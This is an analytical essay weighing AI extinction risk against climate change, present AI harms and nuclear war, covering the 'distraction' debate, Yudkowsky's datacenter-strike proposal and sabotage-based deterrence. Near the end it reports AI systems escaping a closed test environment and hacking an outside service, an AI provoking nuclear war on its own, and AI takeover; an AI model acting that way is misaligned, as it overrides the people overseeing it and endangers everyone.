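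Self-interest may well shape what governments say about both dangers, but the claim that they exaggerate them is harder to accept. Governments that wanted to exaggerate the climate threat would presumably act as though they believed in it. Yet McKibben reports that in the month the Antalya talks collapsed, the United States, China and Russia jointly announced that they wanted more oil production. On AI, people in government disagree with each other. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on advanced AI development, while President Trump revoked an earlier AI safety order on his first day back in office.

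Prideaux and the guest blogger have noticed opposite biases, and both could be partly right, because Prideaux is talking about public attention and the guest blogger about official policy. But each has found either that the danger they were already inclined to doubt gets too little scrutiny or that the one they already cared about is neglected. We would expect this if people notice unequal treatment mainly when it goes against them.

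### A campaigner who worries about both

McKibben wrote one of the first books about global warming for general readers, *The End of Nature* (1989), and has signed the AI extinction statement. In *The Two Horsemen* he responds to the weekend in September 2026 when AI industry leaders said they would support some kind of slowdown. He writes that nothing like it had happened in forty years of the climate fight, and he thinks it might provide an opening for common sense on AI and climate at once.

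McKibben sees the two problems meeting in the data center, which he describes as a device for burning natural gas. He cites a forecast that American data centers will increase their daily use of gas by 15 billion cubic feet in the decade to 2035, more than the current consumption of all but four countries. Other people in the climate movement think this emphasis is a mistake. McKibben's *Hold my (warm) beer* (2026) quotes Aniket Shah, a sustainability strategist at the bank Jefferies, who asked the finance industry not to let AI overshadow talks on emissions and said that data centers are not among the top five causes of the problem. Al Gore similarly said that uncovered landfills emit several times as much as all AI data centers combined. McKibben grants this but doubts that fear of AI will make people forget climate change. He says that data centers have started a good public argument about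 air pollution and that the weather, including an El Niño in the Pacific that had reached record strength, will keep climate change on people's minds.

In *A human environmentalism* (2026), McKibben calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" that the world he was born into has faced, but not the only one. He also takes seriously the people who see a non-trivial chance that AI will kill most or all of us within months or years. Many of them are current or former employees of the leading AI companies. He writes that anything that realistically threatens billions of deaths should be unconscionable, and that he would like to pull the plug on AI while that is still possible.

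One could also charge McKibben with inconsistency, since he calls climate change the biggest threat by far but accepts that AI has a non-trivial chance of killing everyone soon. He may think "non-trivial" means well under 1%. He may give more weight to harm that is certain and already under way, or to other species, since he says he loves the creatures he shares the world with as well as the people. Any of these would make his view consistent. Someone with Ord's numbers could rank the dangers the other way around and sign the same statement.

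His example refutes the claim that a person must choose between the two worries. The remedy he favors, fewer data centers, serves both causes, so he rarely has to trade one against the other. But a foundation with a fixed budget has to decide whether its next grant goes to AI safety research or to clean energy. And Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower pace of development but also expects AI to help solve the climate crisis, so on his view every year of delay also harms the climate.

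## Whether attention to AI extinction takes attention from other harms

In May 2023, the week Hinton explained why he had left Google, the CNN anchor Jake Tapper asked him whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers, naming Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group until late 2020. She and six colleagues had written a paper warning that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, pick up prejudices from the text they learn from. Gebru says Google fired her after a dispute over the paper, while Google says she resigned. In the CNN (2023) transcript, Hinton replies that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns" from his, and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He adds that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

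Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, answered Hinton a few days later in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She had left Google in 2019 after organizing against its work on military drones. She called his interviews a "redemption tour" by someone who hadn't shown up when Gebru and others were taking real risks. Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to worry about something farther off.

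Whittaker accuses Hinton of both hypocrisy and wrong priorities. To be a hypocrite, he must break a principle he professes. Whittaker says that warnings from inside a company work only if the people who give them are safe, so anyone who keeps quiet while the company punishes a colleague tacitly endorses the punishment. This principle supports the charge better than "People should worry about AI taking over", which nobody breaks by staying out of a dispute about biased training data. Hinton's remark that it is easier to speak after leaving lends her some support. Her criticism of what he did in 2020 is fair, but it has no bearing on whether AI might take over.

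Hinton and Whittaker disagree about priorities partly because they use "existential" in different senses. Hinton means a threat to everybody, while Whittaker means harm grave enough to threaten the people it falls on, such as disabled people and precarious workers. She suspects that Hinton discounts this harm because he is rich and it can't touch him. His wealth might explain why he finds an AI takeover more vivid than the harms she describes, but a takeover would harm precarious workers too. Whittaker also thinks the takeover is "largely kind of made up", and if she is right about that, her priorities follow without any claim about his wealth.

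Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. That August he told Rolling Stone India (*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, 2023) that he had had no interactions with Gebru at Google. He had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he trusted held conflicting views of it. This is a reason not to take sides on her firing, but a weaker reason for silence about the harms in her paper, which he could have discussed without mentioning her job. He still thought the possibility of AI replacing us was the more serious threat, but he said bias and discrimination needed urgent attention too. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he called the risks from people misusing AI "more urgent" than a takeover, and said he had chosen to warn about the takeover because people didn't seem to understand it.

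Hinton appeals to neglectedness, and this argument works only if his warnings don't take attention away from people who talk about present harms.

### The distraction argument

Many critics think the warnings don't. Within days of the AI executives' call for a slowdown in September 2026, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued in The Intercept that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way of not addressing the harms already known. Her argument comes to something like this:

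1. Warnings about extinction get a lot of attention from the public and from lawmakers.
2. Whatever attention extinction gets, AI's existing harms lose.
3. The existing harms deserve that attention more.
4. Therefore people should talk less about extinction.

Lennard doesn't try to settle whether the executives believe their own warnings. Her evidence is that they spoke just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The timing may bear on why they spoke, but warnings can be convenient for a company without distracting anyone. Extinction had been in the news on and off since 2023, and the opposition she describes grew anyway. She could reply that it would have grown faster without that coverage.

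The second premise, that attention to AI extinction takes attention from other harms, matters most to people who think the risk is real but small. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% will reject the third premise, and so the argument, whatever they think of the second. Someone whose p(doom) is practically zero already has a reason to drop the subject, because time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted even if it wouldn't have gone to another problem.

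Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a more elaborate version from press articles and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It helps companies steer discussion toward the future.
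- It leads politicians to write bills about systems that don't exist yet.

According to this argument, if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find the causal claims weakest. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, which it probably set off as well. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates about their industries, but they usually played down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

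Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that a company could distract people to some extent if it talked only about future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Some remedies also compete. Removing prejudice from training data makes sense if bias is the problem, but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His employer matters little because the reasoning is fully stated. The evidence is a bigger problem. Newsom's deepfake bills show that present harms still got some attention in a year of extinction warnings, but not how much they would have got without the warnings. Moreover, Trump later revoked Biden's order.

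Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, used search and funding data to examine whether attention to extinction from AI takes attention from other harms. He estimated how Google searches about other subjects changed as searches about extinction from AI rose. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of his other estimates were too close to zero to tell whether interest rose or fell. The estimates measure cause and effect only if no hidden factor drives both kinds of search. Grunewald doubted that this condition held, and he called the evidence weak.

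Grants support the same conclusion. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, having given it $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so these may partly reflect decisions made before the statement. At most, they rule out a sudden collapse in funding.

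### Worry and attention

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by including people who don't see the warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

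The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The third and largest experiment found a smaller rise in present-harm ratings, 0.12 points, but Hoes and Gilardi could not rule out chance after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

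One result gave the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

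The caution is sensible. The experiments used five headlines, which can't reproduce the effect of three years of news coverage, and they ended more than two years before the warnings Lennard was writing about. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas an editor has to choose which one goes at the top of the front page.

Psychologists have tested the general idea on other dangers. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly gave people a large new worry, as a natural experiment. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers suggest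 that attention may be finite even if there is little evidence that worry is.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, found much the same in Britain. They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first wave of the pandemic. Concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and people rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. The team also examined about 124 million British tweets, where discussion of climate change did fall, according to the British Psychological Society.

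Other results point in different directions. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about the climate contained less fear and anger, as a finite pool of worry would predict. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, mentions findings that worry about the climate also drops during armed conflicts, and describes the evidence as mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool with a rival hypothesis, affect generalization, in which worry about one danger increases worry about others. The rise in concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment would fit that hypothesis.

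If worry and attention do behave differently, defenders of extinction warnings have been answering a version of the charge that is too easy. People can care about biased software as much as before and still read, talk and hear less about it. But the pandemic findings don't carry over directly, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, whereas a reporter who starts covering AI because of the extinction risk may well go on to write about deepfakes.

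### Why people seldom say this about other problems

Scott Alexander doubts that the distraction argument is really about attention. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* he responds to readers who had defended the economist Daron Acemoglu's version of it, and asks why nobody makes the same complaint about other pairs of problems. Nobody says we should worry about police who fake evidence instead of police brutality, opposes preparing for pandemics on the grounds that people are dying of pneumonia now, or tells campaigners against nuclear war to think about the civil war in Ethiopia.

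Alexander borrows two terms from economics. He calls two problems complements if interest in one increases interest in the other, and substitutes if it reduces interest in the other. Police brutality and police faking evidence are probably complements, because each makes people more suspicious of the police. Most pairs of problems hardly affect each other. He says, with some sarcasm, that it would be odd if present and future AI risks were the only two substitutes.

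He finds one exception, which is when two causes share a budget. A charity for disabled people, for example, has to choose between funding research into cures and supporting people living with disabilities now. He thinks AI is different, because the people paying for work on extinction would otherwise spend their money on nuclear war or pandemics, or, in Elon Musk's case, on a giant tunnel through the moon. That was a reasonable description of a few private donors, but a government office with one budget for all of AI's risks would face the same kind of choice as the charity.

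Another writer who worries about AI extinction thinks Alexander wasn't cynical enough, and explains the complaint by group status. If governments act on the extinction risk, they in effect admit that the people who warned about it were right, so those people will get a more respectful hearing on everything else and their critics a less respectful one. The police examples sound absurd because the same campaigners tend to care about both problems, so attention to one doesn't threaten any group's status. The complaint sounds natural when the campaigners are opponents. For example, an American on the left might well say that sending troops after drug cartels distracts from methadone clinics and reducing poverty.

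This explanation fits Whittaker's interview quite well. She complained that people had ignored warnings from women, particularly Black women, and were now taking the same subject seriously because they were "hearing it from the father", a reference to Hinton's nickname, the Godfather of AI. But she said this openly, and the complaint isn't petty, because who gets a hearing affects which laws get written. Even if critics care about status, they may be right that attention to AI extinction takes attention from other harms.

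A simpler explanation is that when people who think AI extinction is a fantasy call it a distraction, they mostly mean, politely, that the problem isn't real. If newspapers were full of stories about police officers possessed by demons, a police reformer would naturally call the demons a distraction from corruption, and nobody would accuse the reformer of misunderstanding the economics of attention. On this explanation, the two sides disagree about the probability of extinction.

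### Limited hours, grants and front pages

The critics' best reply is that legislatures have limited time, even if people's concern is unlimited. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press in 2023 that talk of extinction harms practical policy work. He has a commercial interest in customers being less worried about AI, but the effect he describes is plausible. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said that they weren't belittling those subjects but thought other forums suited them better.

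The effect on other harms depends on whether interest in extinction adds more time for AI than it uses. Suppose a legislature spends ten days a year on hearings about AI, all on present harms. Then extinction gets into the news, and the legislature spends five days on it.

| Total days on AI after the warnings | Days on extinction | Days left for present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | 5 | 8 |
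| 17 | 5 | 12 |

The critics are right in the first two rows, even though the total rises in the second. In the last row, present harms gain two days because lawmakers have become interested in AI generally. The search data and the grants from 2023 look more like the last row, and the roundtables look more like the first. The pattern could easily differ between institutions. A single hearing can also serve both causes if it is about something like letting outsiders inspect a company's models.

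Even where warnings about AI extinction take attention from other harms, the people who give them aren't being inconsistent, since every campaign takes attention that another could have had. But they can't dismiss the objection by saying that people can care about two things at once. They have to argue that extinction risk deserves the attention. They may also be wrong about how to attract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings have probably taken fewer campaigners from other causes than the critics fear.

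### How unlikely a danger can be and still deserve attention

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the risk of extinction from AI is easily high enough to deserve attention. A 2023 *Nature* editorial had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replies with a rule from safety engineering: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This rule applies the reasoning behind the doctors' treatment threshold to the question of what deserves attention.

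Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets had warned the night before that the seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was appalled by their advice to delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was more like 1 in 100. With AI, eight billion people could die. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to be extraordinarily sure, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

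Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, so he isn't neutral, but his rule doesn't favor only one side. He also says institutions shouldn't dismiss messengers because they dislike the message, or let people with other interests at stake drown them out, and Whittaker could quote that in defense of Gebru.

One worry about a low bar is that it would also admit far-fetched risks, such as demons possessing policemen. People can imagine any number of ways for everyone to die, and if each deserves attention because the loss would be so great, there will be no attention left for anything else. Price would presumably answer with his advice to listen to experts. Leading AI researchers have warned about extinction, while no comparable group of experts has warned about demons. Price also notes that there are major figures on both sides of the AI debate.

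A danger can also deserve attention without deserving more than other dangers. The skeptic mentioned earlier puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. If a year of hearings could reduce that chance by 1%, it would save 80 lives on average, which is well worth a legislature's time. But if the same hearings could prevent 200 deaths from faulty medical software, the skeptic should choose the software. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the same proportional reduction would save eight million lives on average.

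Price accepts that time and money are finite and recommends that people work on short-term and long-term risks together, partly because regulation has to deal with both. His recommendation is a good answer to anyone who wants the subject dropped. It doesn't settle how a legislature should divide its ten days of hearings, because that depends on how large the probability of extinction is and how much a day of hearings would change it.

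## The charge that people who worry about AI ignore nuclear war

The 2023 extinction statement names nuclear war alongside AI, so nobody can accuse its signatories of leaving it out. Critics who think people worried about AI are careless about nuclear war can find better evidence in an article Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME on March 29, 2023.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent some twenty years warning about AI. He was responding to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too short. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that everyone on Earth will die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement assembled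 a large cluster of AI chips, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike.

He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". In his view, allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Many readers were appalled, and some misread Yudkowsky. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that wouldn't stop their research. The headline roughly matches his ranking, but his article contains no threat to nuke anyone. Two days after it was published, he explained that he meant a conventional strike on the datacenter, carried out even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply.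 He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He added that he had been explicit because wars start when countries are vague about what they will fight over. If Russia expected the allies to back down and they bombed its datacenter, everyone would be worse off than if the allies had said beforehand that they would do it.

Other critics understood Yudkowsky's proposal but objected that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, while he was proposing to attack countries that hadn't signed. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter in an online discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, thought Israel had been right to attack, but said that nuclear weapons had spread much less than many experts feared without any treaty to bomb anyone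 suspected of having a reactor. That is a good reason to try gentler methods first. It is less reassuring if one believes, as Yudkowsky does, that a single failure with AI would kill everyone, because the world has survived several failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. He expected everyone to die.

### From the article to a draft treaty

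Yudkowsky argued for a ban again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. One commentator summarized their proposal as treating large numbers of AI chips like large numbers of uranium centrifuges. Another understood them to mean that a few big powers could agree among themselves and then drop a bunker-buster on any datacenter they couldn't monitor. The centrifuge comparison makes the idea sound more ordinary than it did in TIME, since international inspectors already monitor centrifuges, but it still relies on military force.

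A team at MIRI drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) to go with the book's argument. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded about fourfold. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused.

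Scher and colleagues do consider war. They note that AI could trigger conflicts by weakening deterrence and rewarding whoever strikes first. They think humanity could probably survive such conflicts but that nobody could undo an AI takeover, so they rank a takeover as the greater concern. Yudkowsky ranks the two the same way, in less calm language.

### Overlooking a risk and accepting it

"You ignore nuclear war" could mean that Yudkowsky never considered it, or that he considered it and is too willing to accept it. The article refutes the first claim, because he raised the subject himself. He then wrote a long clarification about who might retaliate against whom.

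The complaint that Yudkowsky accepts too much risk of nuclear war is more serious, but it doesn't accuse him of inconsistency. If he is nearly certain that everyone will die without a ban, he can regard nuclear war as a horror and still think a small chance of it worth accepting, just as a patient can agree to a dangerous operation knowing that it could kill them. A commenter in another thread about the article, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called it a question of probabilities, writing that nearly everyone will agree the proposals are deranged if the risk from AI is about 1%, and that everyone will want to join the crusade against the machines if it is 50% or more.

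We can estimate where between those figures the answer changes with an invented example. A nuclear power outside the treaty is building a datacenter, and the treaty's members threaten to bomb it. Let p be the probability that AI kills everyone if they do nothing. Suppose that the threat, carried out if necessary, halves this probability but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill four billion of the world's eight billion people. On average, the threat saves p × 0.5 × 8 billion lives from AI and loses 0.1 × 4 billion, or 400 million, to nuclear war. These numbers are equal when p is 10%.

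Someone with a credence of 95% expects the threat to save 3.8 billion lives and cause 400 million deaths. At 1%, the expected number of lives saved falls to 40 million while the expected deaths stay at 400 million, which would make the threat a terrible choice.

The example also shows that a person can support a ban without supporting its enforcement regardless of the consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to their book, that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. At 5%, the threat in the example would save 200 million lives and take 400 million. Someone with that credence could consistently vote for the ban and refuse to enforce it against a nuclear power.

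The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. The table keeps the extra 10 points of nuclear risk and changes the rest.

| Share of the AI risk that the threat removes | Deaths in a nuclear war | Credence in AI extinction at which the trade breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 10% |
| 50% | 8 billion | 20% |
| 10% | 4 billion | 50% |
| 10% | 8 billion | 100% |

So assigning a high probability to AI extinction isn't enough by itself. The threat also has to work, and it matters a great deal whether a nuclear war would leave survivors.

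One critic questioned whether such a threat would work by asking what the United States would do if China gave it three months to disband OpenAI or face a nuclear attack. The critic thought the United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite another demand. This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's plan than to a nuclear ultimatum, since a bombed datacenter stops running whether or not its owner gives in. But the owner can rebuild underground or spread the chips over many sites, and each further strike could provoke retaliation. If the threat removes only a tenth of the risk, even someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not has no reason to make it.

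The premise that some people would survive a nuclear war has some support. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer argues that even launching every nuclear warhead in the world would probably leave some people alive. But his broader point was that killing everyone would be hard by any means, including AI, so a reader who relies on him for the claim about survivors should probably lower p as well. A study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, however, treats both nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as possible but unlikely causes of extinction this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

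Survivors matter even more to someone who counts future generations. If such a person considers extinction a hundred times as bad as the deaths of eight billion people, and half of humanity survives a nuclear war and rebuilds, the break-even credence falls from 10% to 0.1%. If the war kills everyone, it stays at 20%, because both disasters destroy the same future. People who care most about the long term therefore have the strongest reason to be sure whether people would survive and rebuild before they accept the trade.

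Yudkowsky's credence is well above most of these thresholds, though he doesn't claim certainty. Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, which the supplement rejects as an insane degree of confidence. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to accept the trade should dispute the facts, by arguing that his credence is too high, that the threat would fail or that the war would be worse than he supposes. The example leaves out the benefits of AI that a ban would prevent, and including them would raise every threshold.

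It also treats an AI catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns against comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack because similar all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. If harm from AI builds up gradually from many sources, bombing one datacenter would prevent little of it.

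### Deterrence by sabotage

Yudkowsky wanted the great powers to agree first and then act together, whereas Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect them to threaten each other. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from what a country would fear if its rival were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. The rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has a reason to sabotage the project, by corrupting training runs, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing datacenters. Knowing this, no country should dare to rush to build superintelligence.

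"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a standoff in which countries would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring a devastating reply. But under mutual assured destruction, a country can wait until someone attacks it, and if nobody attacks, nothing happens. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so somebody must judge from intelligence reports how close the rival is. If that judgment is wrong, the country will have attacked a nuclear power without provocation.

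AI could also make the nuclear balance less stable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable held in Washington that February, describes how AI might find weapons that a country had kept hidden. A country that expects to lose its weapons may decide to use them while it can. One panelist valued the slowness of human diplomacy in a crisis because it gives both sides time to calm down. A sabotage campaign against a project that is weeks from success would leave very little time for that.

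To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries tell each other which acts would bring which response, build datacenters far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them. Openness would help most against false alarms. A strike on a remote datacenter would kill fewer people and so create less pressure to retaliate, but it would also be easier to order. The precautions also don't settle how close to superintelligence is too close. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

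Hendrycks and colleagues can best defend their proposal by saying that it partly describes the world as it is. If countries already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, the risk of escalation exists whether or not anyone approves of it, and clear rules might lower it. Critics can accept this and still doubt that deterrence will hold. But it would be odd to accuse Hendrycks and colleagues of forgetting about nuclear war, since they took so much of their proposal from the history of preventing it.

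### Whether anyone who warns about AI works on nuclear war

The charge of neglect is false for at least one prominent organization. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Yudkowsky found too mild, funded and helped convene the February 2026 roundtable. More than sixty people from government, universities, industry and philanthropy attended, and a senator and a congressman contributed. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges the institute's funding but does not give the amount. The roundtable was part of a series on AI and global risks that was due to end with a summit in May.

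The roundtable refutes the claim that groups warning about AI take no interest in nuclear war. It doesn't show that every such group is interested, and a critic could fairly reply that the institute was paying for discussion of nuclear weapons only where AI is involved.

The neglectedness argument, which helps explain why AI researchers leave climate change to others, is harder to apply to nuclear war. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over the next decade, but that money buys and maintains weapons, so it isn't evidence that efforts to prevent their use have enough money.

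A sharper version of the charge appeared in The Intercept in September 2026, when Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. He was referring to an incident that Lillis and Cohen (2026) had revealed ten days earlier in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, but it circulated through the American military, which prepared to intercept the ship by force. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, writes that officials discovered the mistake shortly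 before the planned operation.

The incident was alarming, and Biddle is right that it deserved more attention, but he is less fair about standards of proof. He complains that warnings about rogue AI are vague on how everyone would die, then says that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to start a fight with China, the fight to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. With invented probabilities of 10%, 10% and 1% for those steps, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The false report and the preparations really happened, so he has better evidence for the start of his story than anyone has for an AI takeover, but the end is as speculative as the scenarios he dismisses.

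The incident is also awkward for Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and the others because they would have countries decide whether to attack a rival's datacenter based on intelligence reports. In this case, a false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### AI as a cause of nuclear war

Some writers treat the two dangers together. In The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* (2023), Michael Klare, who has covered military technology for the magazine for years, described "robot generals", automated command systems that would tell soldiers where, when and how to fight. He wrote that in some scenarios these systems could end up controlling America's nuclear weapons and start a war that wiped out humanity. Klare returned to nuclear decision-making in *AI Goes to War* in March 2026, after the Pentagon had awarded contracts of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

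By September, Klare was also worried about AI that nobody controls. Klare (2026) argues in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that a superintelligent AI would have no loyalty to people and would pursue its own interests. His evidence includes an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. If an uncontrolled AI ran the kind of command network he described in 2023, a nuclear war and an AI takeover could be the same event.

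AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government would let AI decide on a nuclear launch. In its account, Presidents Biden and Xi easily agreed that AI should not make that decision because neither would ever have considered allowing it, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to give up such a decision. The remaining worry is about people who use AI to help them decide. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think current systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information during a crisis. When researchers at King's College London had chatbots play a war game, the chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons, according to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026). Chatbots in a game face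 no real consequences, so the result is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it is a reason not to ask a chatbot for advice.

An AI might also start a war between other parties without controlling any weapons. Nuclear strategists have long worried about "catalytic" war, in which a third party, usually a small state, an ally or a terrorist group, provokes two nuclear powers into fighting because it stands to gain. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that the third party could be an AI acting on its own, and calls this a plausible near-term problem.

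In the invented example, if the race to build advanced AI makes nuclear war more likely, stopping the race removes some nuclear risk, which must be subtracted from the 10 points that the threat to bomb a datacenter adds. If stopping the race removed more than 10 points, the threat would be worth making even for a person who thinks AI will never kill anyone by itself. But a good part of the danger comes from systems that already exist, and a ban on larger ones would leave those in use. Scher and colleagues deliberately preserve access to current AI, so their limits on training would not have stopped the analyst at Special Operations Command, who needed only a language model that was already available. Preventing a repeat would require rules about how armed forces use AI, such as the testing requirements and limits on launch-related functions that the Federation of American Scientists drew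 up after the roundtable.

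## The question whether you would board a plane with these odds

The best-known version of the comparable-odds charge is about an airplane. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit critical of social media, used it in a March 2023 talk. The talk presented social media as humanity's first contact with AI, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The AI Dilemma*.

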